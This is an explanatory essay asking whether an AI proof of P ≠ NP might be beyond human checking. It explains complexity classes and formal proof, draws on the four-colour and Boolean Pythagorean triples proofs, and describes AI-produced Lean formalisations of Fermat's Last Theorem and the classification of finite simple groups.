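# Machine-found proofs that people cannot follow: could AI settle P versus NP in a way no human can check?

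## The problems, and what a formal proof is

P versus NP is the central open question of complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time and memory problems need. The question is whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Most complexity theorists believe the answer is no (written P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved it. During 2026 AI systems began to prove long-open theorems, often with a version of the proof that a program could check line by line. In March of that year Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist who wrote a popular book on P versus NP, published *The Purpose of Proofs* (2026) on Computational Complexity, the blog he writes with Bill Gasarch. At the end of the post he asked readers to imagine a proof of P ≠ NP that the proof-checking software Lean had fully verified but that they could not understand, and asked,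 "Would you find that satisfying?"

The question matters because a proof usually turns a conjecture into a theorem and also helps people understand why the theorem is true. Fortnow was not sure what a Lean proof adds "besides certainty", and worried that the beauty of proofs would get lost.

### P, NP and groups of friends

Suppose your boss at Meta wants you to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another, an example Fortnow uses in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). Complexity theorists call such a group a clique. If a colleague hands you a list of 300 names, you can easily check it by looking up each of the 44,850 pairs. Finding such a group seems much harder. Even among just 1,000 users, the number of possible groups of 300 has more than 260 digits. You could start with small groups and merge them, but nothing of this sort seems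 to work well, and according to Fortnow nobody knows a significantly faster method than trying all the groups.

An algorithm solves a problem "quickly" if it runs in polynomial time, which means that there is a fixed number k such that, on every input of length n, it stops within nᵏ + k steps. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. *The P versus NP Problem* (Cook, 2022), the official statement of the problem for the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar prize, counts the steps on a Turing machine, the idealised computer that Alan Turing described in 1936. The choice of machine matters little, since a Turing machine can generally simulate more efficient models by at most squaring or cubing the time. A polynomial-time algorithm can still be impractical. Cook points out that no computer could ever finish n¹⁰⁰ steps, even for n = 10. In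 the Facebook example, if the group size stays at 300, trying every group takes roughly n³⁰⁰ steps, which is polynomial but just as impractical. So theorists let the group grow with the network and ask, for instance, whether some half of the members are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for that problem.

NP is the class of problems whose yes-answers are quick to verify. Formally, a problem is in NP if it has a polynomial-time checking procedure that takes an input w and a proposed solution y. The answer for w must be yes exactly when some y, of length at most polynomial in the length of w, passes the check. For cliques, w is the list of friendships and y is the list of names. The definition requires short evidence only for yes-answers. A list of names can show that a large clique exists, but nobody knows of comparably short evidence that would always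 show that none exists. Every problem in P is also in NP, because the checker can ignore y and solve the problem itself. P versus NP is the question of whether the two classes are the same.

Cliques can stand in for the whole of NP because the problem is NP-complete, meaning that it is in NP and that every other problem in NP translates into it in polynomial time. Cook found the first such problems in 1971, Leonid Levin found others independently, and Richard Karp added twenty more a year after Cook. One of Cook's was 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false makes a formula like this one true:

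(A or B or C) and (not-A or B or not-C) and (A or not-B or D) and (not-A or not-C or not-D)

We can translate this into a question about friends by inventing a person for each of the twelve entries. Two people are friends if their entries are in different brackets and don't contradict each other (as A and not-A would). Any group of four mutual friends then has one member from each bracket, and setting the letters so that their entries are true makes the whole formula true. For example, A from the first bracket, B from the second, A from the third and not-C from the fourth are all friends, so the formula is true when A and B are true and C is false. The same translation works for any 3-SAT formula, so a fast method for finding cliques would give a fast method for 3-SAT. Cook's theorem shows that the run of any polynomial-time checker can be written as a formula that can be made true exactly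 when some solution passes the check. A polynomial-time algorithm for one NP-complete problem would therefore put all of NP in P.

The known methods for 3-SAT became slightly faster in October 2026. Researchers had long worked from the hypothesis that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on n variables, for some fixed c above zero. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that OpenAI published an AI proof that the hypothesis is false, using an algorithm whose running time has an exponent of about n·log log n/√(log n), up to a constant factor. That running time is less than exponential but far more than polynomial. With a constant of one and base-two logarithms, the exponent at a million variables is about 0.97 million, only 3% below n. Fortnow adds that the algorithm gives nothing new for some other NP-complete problems, such as the travelling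 salesman problem, because translating them into 3-SAT creates too many variables.

### Circuits and lower bounds

Proving P ≠ NP means showing that something cannot be done, and much of the work on such proofs concerns circuits rather than programs. A Boolean circuit is a fixed network of AND, OR and NOT gates that takes an input of one particular length and produces a single bit. For example, a circuit can check whether any three people in a group of four are all friends, using six inputs, one for each pair. For each of the four possible trios, two AND gates combine its three pairs, and three OR gates then combine the four results, for a total of eleven gates. The same design can check whether any half of a larger group are all friends, but it needs a branch for every possible half, which means 184,756 branches for 20 people and about 138 billion for 40.

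A lower bound is a proof that every algorithm or circuit for a problem, however clever, needs at least a stated amount of time or size. Any polynomial-time algorithm can be converted into circuits of polynomial size, one for each input length n, with gates that reproduce the algorithm's steps. So a proof that the circuits for some NP problem must have superpolynomial size would show that the problem has no polynomial-time algorithm, and therefore that P ≠ NP. Superpolynomial means eventually larger than nᵏ for every fixed k. Such a circuit bound is a stronger claim than P ≠ NP, and might be harder to prove, because a family of circuits can use an unrelated method at every input length, which a single program cannot do.

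AI systems did prove a famous superpolynomial bound in November 2026, but for algebraic circuits, which have addition and multiplication gates in place of logical ones. The problem was to compute the permanent of a square table of numbers. To get the permanent, you pick one entry from each row so that no two share a column, multiply them, and add up the products over all possible picks. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the permanent is ad + bc. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that, according to Anthropic's proof, algebraic circuits for an n-by-n table need size at least 2 to the power of a constant times (log n)^(4/3). Any polynomial nᵏ equals 2^(k·log n), and (log n)^(4/3) eventually outgrows k·log n whatever k is, so no polynomial is enough.

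This does not settle P versus NP, because algebraic circuits could be much weaker than Boolean ones. Fortnow notes that deciding whether a Boolean circuit just two layers deep can ever output "true" is NP-complete, whereas a randomised algorithm can quickly tell whether an algebraic circuit of polynomial size and degree computes anything other than zero.

Lower bounds are hard to prove mostly because they must cover every algorithm, including algorithms for cliques that don't look for cliques. In Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), Fortnow repeats a silly example from Gasarch, an algorithm that computes the eigenvalues of the friendship table (numbers that linear algebra extracts from it) and announces a clique of size k if two of them, at prime-numbered places in the list, differ by more than 1/k. This doesn't work, but a proof of P ≠ NP has to rule it out, along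 with infinitely many other methods that nobody has thought of. Fortnow added in December that the proof would also have to rule out every possible setting of the weights in a neural network.

This isn't quite a convincing argument that the proof must be long or hard, as a reader pointed out in the comments on the June post. Turing's proof that no algorithm can decide whether programs halt takes only a few lines, yet it rules out infinitely many candidates. Suppose a program H could tell, for any program, whether it halts when run on its own text. Let D be a program that runs H on whatever text it receives, then loops forever if H answers "halts" and stops if H answers "loops". When D is run on its own text, H is wrong about it. Another commenter fairly replied that algorithms are easier to rule out when their running time doesn't matter. A more specific obstacle is that arguments like Turing's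 generally still work if all the machines are given instant answers to some extra question. Cook notes that for a suitable choice of extra question P and NP become equal, so an argument that works whatever the extra question is cannot show that they differ.

So the number of algorithms does not force a proof of P ≠ NP to be long. Complexity theorists understand little about what polynomial-time algorithms have in common, beyond the fact that one machine can simulate another. A proof that P = NP could consist of a single algorithm and a proof that it is always correct and runs in polynomial time. But Cook allows that a nonconstructive argument might show P = NP without providing a practical algorithm.

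### Formal proofs

About a century ago David Hilbert gave an exact definition of a proof, which the Stanford doctoral student Stepan Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, restates. A proof is a list of formal statements. Each one is either an axiom from a fixed list or follows from two earlier lines, one reading "A" and the other "A implies B", which together permit you to write down B. The last line is the theorem. Working systems have more rules, for convenience. Here is a small proof that the sum of two even numbers a and b is even, using the rule that equals may replace equals:

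1. a = 2m (given, since a is even)
2. b = 2n (given, since b is even)
3. a + b = 2m + 2n (from lines 1 and 2, replacing equals by equals)
4. a + b = 2(m + n) (from line 3 and the axiom that 2x + 2y = 2(x + y))

A journal would probably leave this proof out, or at most print "2m + 2n = 2(m + n), so the sum is even". The formal version includes every step that the prose version leaves to the reader. A program can check it by comparing patterns of symbols, so it doesn't need to understand what an even number is. If the last line were changed to a + b = 2mn, the check would fail because no rule produces that line.

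Almost nothing in the mathematical literature meets Hilbert's definition. Nesterov knows of no mathematician who ever tried to submit an article with proofs in that form. Journals print something closer to an argument that a formal proof exists, and a referee has to make what Computational Complexity calls a "subjective decision" about whether the argument has enough detail. If the referee finds a small error that the author can repair, people usually still count the argument as a proof.

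Filling every gap makes a formal proof long. In Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), Fortnow uses the term "de Bruijn factor" for the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the human one, and suspects that the factor is very large in complexity theory. A reader replied that it was around 1,000 for three formalisations involving Turing machines with several tapes. For example, if a problem is in P, so is the same problem with yes and no swapped. A person can prove this in one sentence, by saying to run the same algorithm and give the opposite answer. A formal proof also needs definitions of the machine, a step and a running time, and then an argument that the altered machine does what the prose proof assumes. In June 2026 Fortnow could not get an AI system to produce a complete Lean proof of even this. A formal proof can therefore be unreadable when the idea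 behind it is simple, so its length alone is weak evidence of whether people could understand the theorem.

A machine can still check all those lines quickly, which connects formal proof to P versus NP. Like the list of 300 names, a proof is hard to find but quick to check. The question of whether a statement has a formal proof of at most a given length is in NP, and an earlier survey of the field by Fortnow lists deciding whether a statement has a short proof among the NP-complete problems. If P = NP and there were a practical algorithm for NP-complete problems, a computer could find a formal proof of any theorem that has one of reasonable length. Cook remarked that such proofs "may not be initially intelligible to humans".

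The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes Lean, introduced in 2013, as a proof assistant, which is software that can verify proofs that people, and now AI systems, write as code. A small core program called the kernel accepts or rejects each step. Human experts review Mathlib, Lean's shared library of definitions and theorems.

In the autumn of 2026 AI systems proved several famous conjectures, with Lean versions of the proofs. Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, described 722 manuscripts, including OpenAI's proof of the unique games conjecture, an important claim about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions. Fortnow noted that none of them brought P versus NP any closer to being settled. In November the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported that Anthropic's models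 had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers. P versus NP was still open on 3 December, according to *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI.

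## What it could mean that people cannot check a proof

Fortnow's imagined proof of P ≠ NP, which Lean accepts and nobody understands, suggests an argument that goes roughly like this:

1. AI systems will find proofs of results like P ≠ NP.
2. Some of these proofs will exceed what any person can follow.
3. What nobody can follow, nobody can check.
4. So we will hold results that nobody can check.

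Versions of this worry are common. Yu (2025), in *Truth Without Comprehension*, expected AI proofs to "surpass what any human could verify in a lifetime", leaving mathematicians to rubber-stamp them. Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* uses P versus NP as its example. Within two sentences it moves from proofs that we can't understand to proofs that we can't trust, and this easily missed step is premise 3.

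Premise 2 is still partly a forecast. In September 2026 OpenAI released a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. Gamburd (2026) writes in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* that some ten thousand software agents produced it in 88 hours. It had 166 pages of text and 616,000 lines of Lean, and as far as was publicly known at the time, no one had read it in full. Gamburd distinguished unread proofs like this one, which he thought people presumably could read, from unreadable ones. He expected unreadable proofs "before too long", because the training of these systems rewards proofs that pass the proof checker, whether or not anyone can read them.

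Premise 3 depends on what "check" means. People use the word for at least five things:

- Machine check: a program verifies every step.
- Spot check: a person could verify any step that someone picks out.
- Shared check: a group of people verifies all the steps, each taking a part.
- Survey: one person follows the whole proof.
- Explanation: someone can say why the theorem is true and reuse the idea elsewhere.

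In the four-line proof about even numbers above, all five happen more or less at once. In longer proofs, some can happen without the others. Philosophers have made some of these distinctions before. Secco and Pereira (2017), in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, borrow a distinction between local surveyability (being able to verify the steps mechanically) and global surveyability (grasping that the steps are enough to prove the theorem). Lamberov, in *Three Types of Surveyability of Mathematical Proof*, adds a "mesoscopic" kind in between, where a person grasps steps in groups.

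A random spot check gives little assurance that a long proof is correct. If one step in a million is wrong, a person who checks a hundred random steps has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding the error. A spot check is more useful when the person picks the steps for a reason. The physics paper *On Rare Nonresonant Regions and Subdiffusive Transport* (2026) suggests isolating manageable pieces of a long machine proof and rederiving them with more familiar methods.

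Mathematicians already share the work of checking some proofs. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London told Live Science that "there are papers in mathematics where nobody understands the whole paper", because each of 20 authors understands only their own part. Buzzard thought this was fine. Someone still has to make sure that the parts fit together.

A person can understand the main ideas of a proof without checking every step. Shortly before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had made progress on the same fluid problem with machine assistance. Gamburd relates that Buckmaster explained the main ideas to the mathematician Terence Tao in a half-hour phone call, which is far too short to verify the details. A reader can also agree with every line of a proof and still have no idea why the theorem is true. *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*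 (Enayat, 2026) retells a thought experiment by the philosopher Yehuda Rav, who imagined a machine called PYTHIAGORA that instantly answers "true" or "false" to any mathematical statement. If mathematicians wanted only truth, they could then stop proving things. Rav thought they would lose a great deal, because proofs also contain methods, constructions and links to other problems.

The four-step argument looks much weaker once we separate these meanings. If "check" means survey, premise 3 is trivially true, because surveying a proof means following it, and the conclusion adds nothing to premise 2. If it means a machine check, premise 3 is false, as two older computer proofs show. The conclusion sounds alarming because it suggests that we would have no good reason to believe the results. That would follow only if premise 3 held for every kind of check that can give us such a reason.

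A different worry remains. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, warned that mathematicians may soon have a machine-verified proof of an important theorem but nobody who can explain it. Tao treats verification as only the second of five stages: finding the proof, verifying it, writing it up clearly, getting other mathematicians to digest it, and giving the result its place in the textbooks.

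### Why a proof can be hard to follow

The most obvious reason people might be unable to check a proof is its length. A proof becomes too long for one person to survey well before it becomes too long for spot checks or shared checks. But its length depends on which definitions and theorems the reader already has. The computer scientist Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, suggests measuring length relative to a shared library of these. For example, a proof that can use the word "group" in its algebraic sense doesn't have to spell out the definition every time.

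A proof can also be hard to check because it is badly written. Tao finds the spelling and grammar of AI proofs nearly flawless, but says the proofs often dwell on trivialities and rush through or even obscure the most interesting parts. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) reports that other mathematicians complain that AI proofs are "not written for humans". Tao adds that polish can hide where the difficulty is. In a human paper, an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma shows readers the hard part, but they lose that signal when every step looks equally easy. Bad writing is probably the least worrying obstacle to checking a proof, since a person or another AI can rewrite it.

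A short, well-written proof can also rest on concepts that nobody has learned yet. The mathematician Akshay Venkatesh, whom Gamburd quotes, imagined machines changing mathematical language so completely that mathematicians of today and of the near future might barely understand each other, "at least without a great effort". People could learn to follow such a proof by studying its concepts, though this may take years. A good new definition shortens a proof but gives the reader more to learn. Letovsky points out that an AI can also make a proof needlessly long by failing to introduce definitions for recurring patterns.

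Finally, a proof may consist of a great many cases with no unifying idea. Better prose and more study won't help much unless someone finds a different proof. The next two examples are both like this, to different degrees.

### The four-colour theorem

In 1852 Francis Guthrie noticed that he could colour the counties of England with four colours so that neighbouring counties always differed, and asked whether four colours were enough for every map. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976 that they are, using a computer for much of the proof.

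A person can follow the strategy, which *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem* (Wilson, 2016) explains. If some maps needed five colours, there would be a smallest such map, the smallest counterexample. If it had a country with exactly three neighbours, you could remove that country, colour the smaller map with four colours, put the country back and give it a colour that its neighbours don't use. So the smallest counterexample has no such country. Mathematicians call a configuration (a country or a group of countries) reducible if an argument like this shows that the smallest counterexample can't contain it. A list of configurations is unavoidable if every map must contain at least one of them. An unavoidable list of reducible configurations proves the theorem, because the smallest counterexample would have to contain one of them, and it can't.

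In 1879 Alfred Kempe thought he had such a list, with just four entries: countries with two, three, four or five sides. The list is unavoidable. We only need to consider maps where three countries meet at every corner. If such a map has F countries, they have 6 − 12/F sides on average, so at least one has five or fewer. But Kempe's argument that the five-sided country is reducible contained a mistake, which Percy Heawood found in 1890.

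Later mathematicians replaced the five-sided country with larger configurations. In 1913 George Birkhoff showed that a diamond of four five-sided countries is reducible. The diamond is surrounded by a ring of six countries, which can be coloured in 31 essentially different ways. Sixteen of these colourings extend directly to the diamond, and the other fifteen do so after some colours are swapped elsewhere in the map. A person can check these cases by hand, but a ring of 14 countries has 199,291 such colourings.

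Appel and Haken's list had nearly two thousand configurations. In the 1990s Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas cut it to 633. Of these, 137 have rings of 14 countries, and Gonthier (2008), in *Formal Proof*, estimates that a ring of that size requires checking about 20 million cases. At one case a minute, eight hours a day, 250 days a year, one person would need about 167 years to check one of these configurations, and a thousand people would need about 23 years to check all 137. So the computer scientist Lipton (2009), in *the four color theorem*, was right to call the Appel–Haken proof "not checkable by a human" in the sense that no one person could check every case, though a person can easily check any single case, and it is just about imaginable that many people could share the whole check.

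A proof with a shorter list of configurations isn't always simpler. *An Unavoidable Set of D-Reducible Configurations* (Steinberger, 2009) uses 2,822 configurations, but they are all of one type, which can be checked by extending the colourings of the surrounding ring without first altering the map.

People disagreed about which kind of check to trust. Appel recalled an early talk where listeners over forty couldn't believe that a computer's proof was correct, while those under forty couldn't believe that 700 pages of hand calculations were correct. Rerunning the program was weak evidence because, as Gonthier notes, it can't reveal a programmer's mistake. In a *Letter to Mathematical Intelligencer* (1986), the computer scientist John McCarthy argued that the proof should use the computer more. He proposed writing a program and proving that the theorem is true if the program outputs yes.

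Gonthier finished something close to this in 2005, using the proof assistant Coq. He wrote a program that tests whether a configuration is reducible, then formally proved that whenever the program returns "yes", the configuration is reducible. With that general result, the formal proof for each configuration takes only a few lines, which apply the result and run the program. People can study the general result instead of looking at the 20 million cases. Gonthier had begun in 2000 with part of the 1990s code, but he could not be sure he had correctly stated what the code was supposed to do, so he ended up formalising the whole theorem.

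The theorem has therefore passed a complete machine check, but it is less clear how well anyone can explain it. People can explain the strategy and have reused its methods, but the strategy doesn't explain why a suitable list exists. Thomas, who had helped shorten the proof, wrote in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* in 1998 that the theorem was "not yet fully understood". The formal proof may have helped a little. While working on it, Gonthier was surprised to find new mathematics, including a new combinatorial description of the maps that one can draw on a flat surface.

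### The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem

The boolean Pythagorean triples problem is whether every positive whole number can be painted red or blue so that no three numbers of the same colour satisfy a² + b² = c². For example, 3, 4 and 5 can't all be red, because 9 + 16 = 25. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) proved that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825.

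The positive half of the result is easy to verify, since a computer can check a finished painting in a second. The negative half has to exclude every one of the 2⁷⁸²⁵ possible paintings, a number with 2,356 digits. Heule and colleagues first turned the problem into a formula much like the 3-SAT example above. For each triple it contains two brackets, such as

(3 is red or 4 is red or 5 is red) and (3 is blue or 4 is blue or 5 is blue)

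They then split the problem into a million subproblems and had a program show that none of them has a solution. This took about 35,000 hours of processor time, or two days on 800 processors. The proof filled almost 200 terabytes, which was too much to share, so they published a 68-gigabyte certificate. Anyone can use it to regenerate the full proof in about 13,000 hours of processor time and check it in another 16,000.

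Most of the proof is a long list of new brackets, each of which follows from earlier ones. To verify a typical line, you suppose that everything in the new bracket is false and follow what the earlier brackets then force, until you reach a contradiction. A patient person could check some of the lines this way but could not even read the whole proof, because 200 terabytes at twenty characters a second would take about 300,000 years without sleep. A million people could read it in about four months, but verifying a line takes much more work than reading it.

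The machine check, on the other hand, is very good. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes a second check of the proof. A different program first regenerated the proof in a more detailed form, which filled 389 terabytes. A formally verified checker then took 2,608 days of processor time to confirm that none of the million subproblems has a solution. This settles the theorem, provided the formula correctly expresses the original problem. Heule and colleagues used a program of only 19 lines to write the formula, so a person can check that part.

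People can follow a small part of the explanation. In every successful painting of the numbers up to 7,824, the numbers 5,180 and 5,865 have the same colour, and 625 and 7,800 both have the other one. Since 5,180² + 5,865² = 7,825² and 625² + 7,800² = 7,825², painting 7,825 either red or blue would complete a triple of a single colour. You can verify both sums on a calculator, but only the computation shows that those four numbers must have those colours. Heule and colleagues call proofs of this type "a giant heap of random information" from a human point of view, and ask whether a human-readable proof exists or whether the huge case distinction is the best there is.

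A schoolchild can understand every concept involved, so none of this opacity comes from unfamiliar ideas, and better writing wouldn't remove much of it. The four-colour proof also has masses of cases, but it has an idea about which cases to look at and why they are enough. If an AI proof of P ≠ NP had a strategy like that, complexity theorists could learn it and leave the cases to the machine, whereas a proof like the Pythagorean one would teach them little beyond the fact that P ≠ NP.

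### Whether computer proofs make mathematics empirical

A machine check may still seem second-rate, because it involves trusting a physical device. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko made this argument about the four-colour theorem in 1979. As Secco and Pereira reconstruct it, a proof traditionally convinces people, a person can survey it, and it can be turned into a formal proof. Tymoczko thought that the four-colour proof was convincing and formalisable but not surveyable, since nobody could verify its calculations in a lifetime. Mathematicians believed the result because they trusted the computer, and that trust rested on "a complex set of empirical factors", so running the program was a kind of experiment. He concluded that the theorem was the first mathematical proposition known a posteriori, meaning from experience rather than by reasoning alone, and that the concept of proof had to change.

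Secco and Pereira complain that Tymoczko uses "survey" very loosely, sometimes to mean taking in a proof at a glance and sometimes to mean verifying it step by step. Tymoczko's argument works only if surveying a proof means one person verifying every step. If it meant grasping how the proof works, the Appel–Haken proof would be reasonably surveyable.

Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused a proof with its verification. If a good mathematician writes a proof that is too complex for me to follow, it is still a proof in the ordinary sense, and so is one written by a computer that uses our methods. Teller also thinks of verification as following a proof step by step, but he holds that whether people can do this doesn't affect whether it is a proof. He seems right about the word "proof", but his reply doesn't quite explain how we know that the computer's proof is correct. Tymoczko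 could grant Teller's point and say that we know it from experience.

Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker, also in 1980, accepted that relying on a calculation has an empirical side but denied that this was new. When you do a long multiplication on paper, you trust that you didn't slip, so by Tymoczko's standard much of traditional mathematics was already partly empirical. They saw verifying the steps as the same kind of activity whether a person or a machine does it, so a person's survey of a proof and a machine check differ only in degree. Paulson (2023) makes a similar point in *When is a computer proof a proof?* Mathematicians already rely on a vast literature that they haven't checked themselves, so Paulson suggests they might trust some software too.

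Tyler Burge took the opposite view in 1998, arguing that we can know the four-colour theorem a priori even though its proof relies on a computer. His argument starts from memory. If you use a lemma that you remember proving yesterday, you don't first test your memory, and your conclusion doesn't become an experimental finding. Burge separates justification, which you have when you can cite good reasons for a belief, from entitlement. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Cognition through Understanding* explains entitlement as a positive standing that a belief can have even if you can't cite any reasons for it. You are entitled to rely on your memory unless you have grounds for doubt, and Burge extends this to a computer that carries out our reasoning for us. Burge therefore uses "check" to mean a machine check that takes the place of a person's own.

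Burge's view fits Appel and Haken's proof well, because they knew what their program did at each stage. It doesn't fit a theorem that a language model simply outputs, since nobody can say in comparable detail how the model produced it. The view also fits a proof checker that applies rules people understand, even if the proof came from an AI that nobody understands. The entitlement to rely on the checker lapses if there is reason to think it is faulty.

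None of these arguments is about explanation, which may be what many mathematicians wanted. Thurston (1994) thought the four-colour controversy came from a desire to understand rather than from doubt about the theorem. And even if Tymoczko is right that we know such theorems only from experience, that doesn't mean we know them less well. The logician Dag Prawitz, whom Secco and Pereira also discuss, agreed with Tymoczko that this knowledge comes from experience, but added that a computer's report of a proof can deserve more trust than a person's.

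## How few people have understood the longest human proofs

Prawitz suggested that a computer's report of a proof deserves more trust than a person's. Whether he is right depends partly on how reliable people's reports are. Mathematicians accept many theorems whose proofs only a few of them have read. If this works well, accepting a proof of P ≠ NP that nobody can follow might be just a more extreme version of what they already do. The best test cases are the longest and hardest proofs that people have written.

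### Fermat's Last Theorem

Around 1637 Pierre de Fermat wrote in the margin of a book that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. In June 1993 Andrew Wiles presented a proof in three lectures in Cambridge. Kevin Buzzard, then a second-year graduate student, went to the first. In *FLT* (2026), a post on Xena, his blog about Lean, he recalls that he found the lecture "completely incomprehensible" and skipped the other two to go on holiday.

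According to Anthropic, several mathematicians spent two months going through the proof Wiles had presented before one of them asked him a question that exposed a critical gap. Wiles tried to fix it for a year, first alone and then with his former student Richard Taylor. He was close to giving up when he realised that an approach he had discarded would work. The corrected proof appeared in May 1995 and ran to 129 pages.

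Those 129 pages depend on a lot of earlier work. The argument starts by supposing that Fermat was wrong, so that aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ for some prime p. Gerhard Frey had suggested looking at the curve y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ), which would then have very strange properties. The rest of the argument shows that no such curve can exist:

1. A theorem of Barry Mazur's from the 1970s shows that the curve satisfies a technical condition needed in step 3.
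2. Wiles shows that the curve corresponds to a modular form, which is a function with a great deal of symmetry. He gets his starting point from a theorem of Robert Langlands and Jerrold Tunnell.
3. Modular forms come in levels, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. A theorem of Kenneth Ribet's shows that the curve must also correspond, in a weaker sense, to a form of level 2.
4. There are no forms of the required kind at level 2, so the curve doesn't exist and Fermat was right.

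Someone who has read every word of Wiles's paper may still be taking results by Mazur, Langlands, Tunnell and Ribet on trust. Buzzard puts the literature behind Fermat's Last Theorem at thousands of pages.

Nobody seems to have counted the people who know the whole proof. Buzzard has said in talks that he believes no human, alive or dead, knows every detail, but this is one expert's guess. He is still "99.9% sure" that the proof is fine and thinks most number theorists are 100% sure, though both figures are informal. He is more worried about papers that assume results "known to the experts" without citing a proof.

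In August 2026 dozens of agents running Anthropic's model Claude wrote a complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, which Anthropic released in September. *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* gives its size as 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of Lean, or 10.5 million without automatically generated boilerplate, which is over five times the size of Mathlib. People occasionally commented on priorities, but the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. The agents followed a simplified version of Wiles's argument that Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Taylor had written up in 1995. Before working on a statement, they usually had other agents check whether it was true, which caught several false ones early. Their argument works only for prime exponents from 17 upwards, but for smaller ones they could use an existing formal proof that covers every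 odd prime below 37.

Anthropic sent the code to Buzzard, who was running a five-year, £1 million project to formalise the same theorem. He saw the email at a music festival, dismissed its author as a crank, and missed the news for a week. His computer quickly ran out of memory when he tried to compile the code. He writes in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that he told Anthropic he couldn't make any claims about the work until he had seen it compile. The company then lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Even on that machine, the code took nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib. Buzzard also ran a separate program, comparator, to test whether the code proves the intended statement, and the proof passed.

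Buzzard also looked for cheating. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he had an AI agent pick out every line that was neither a definition nor a proof. It found about 100, which he read and found harmless. He read less than 0.001% of the code in this search, but he could be confident about the rest because Lean had checked it.

Buzzard thinks the formal proof tells mathematicians "essentially nothing" about the mathematics, since they already believed the theorem and the code follows the early literature. The proof also doesn't show that every paper in that literature is correct. In *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, Asher (2026) had AI agents compare parts of the code with the papers it cites. Some of the formal results cover only the Frey curve, while the published theorems are more general, and others use different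 definitions. Asher did not establish any error in the papers, but a formal proof that needed only a special case of one of these theorems might not reveal a mistake in the general version.

### The classification of finite simple groups

A group is a collection of transformations that you can combine and undo. For example, there are 24 ways to rotate a cube so that it looks the same, since any of the six faces can be on top in any of four orientations. Doing two of these rotations in a row has the same effect as one of the 24. Finite groups break down into simple groups, roughly as whole numbers break down into primes. The classification is a complete list of the finite simple groups, with 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions. The largest exception, the Monster, has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements.

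The hard part is proving that the list is complete. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) puts the original proof at roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. These figures are estimates, and Scientific American noted in 2015 that some people put the length closer to 10,000 pages. At ten pages a day, 250 days a year, one person would need six years to read 15,000 pages once. That is possible in principle, but ten pages a day is fast for this material, and the articles differ in notation and in what they leave out.

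Daniel Gorenstein, who had coordinated much of the work, announced in 1983 that the classification was complete. He believed that another mathematician had dealt with the "quasithin" groups, one of the main cases, but the manuscript on them was unfinished. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled this gap in 2004. 机器之心's *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026) puts their proof at 1,221 pages, about nine times as long as Wiles's. Anyone who cited the theorem as proved during those 21 years was relying on a premature announcement. Remmert and Waldecker, in *Big mathematics*, treat the project as a chance to study the roles of trust and consensus in mathematics.

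Few people could repair such a gap, and their number may be shrinking. The Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, in *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), says that nobody had been able to read the proof from beginning to end. This is hard to verify, but it would be surprising if many people had. Scientific American's article was about ageing mathematicians trying to preserve the proof before they died. Aschbacher, Smith, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon had just published a 350-page overview. Lyons and Solomon were also working on a new version of the full proof, which Rachel Thomas (2015), in *Rewriting the enormous theorem*, calls a "Herculean task". Ten of its planned twelve volumes have since come out. The new version has its own errata list. One correction moves a group called G₂(8) from one set to another in two definitions.

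Formalising the classification looked far off until very recently. A team of 15 people had taken six years to formalise its first big piece, the theorem that every simple group with an odd number of elements has a prime number of elements. As 韩 (2026) reports in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, researchers at Tsinghua and Warwick used AI to formalise that theorem and three more between January and August 2026, in more than 994,000 lines of code. One of the researchers said that they were still an enormous distance from formalising the whole classification.

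Less than two months after that report, on 26 October, Axiom Math released a formal proof of the whole classification. Its staff had directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues count 43.1 million lines and 715 papers and books. They report that Lean's kernel checked every step, though that check does not show whether the definitions in the code are the right ones. The formal proof has nearly 2,900 lines of code for each page of the original.

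The agents found many errors in the published arguments. Axiom describes most as minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and conditions an author forgot to state. But 34 were serious enough for the company to call them "noteworthy deviations", and the worst concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem.

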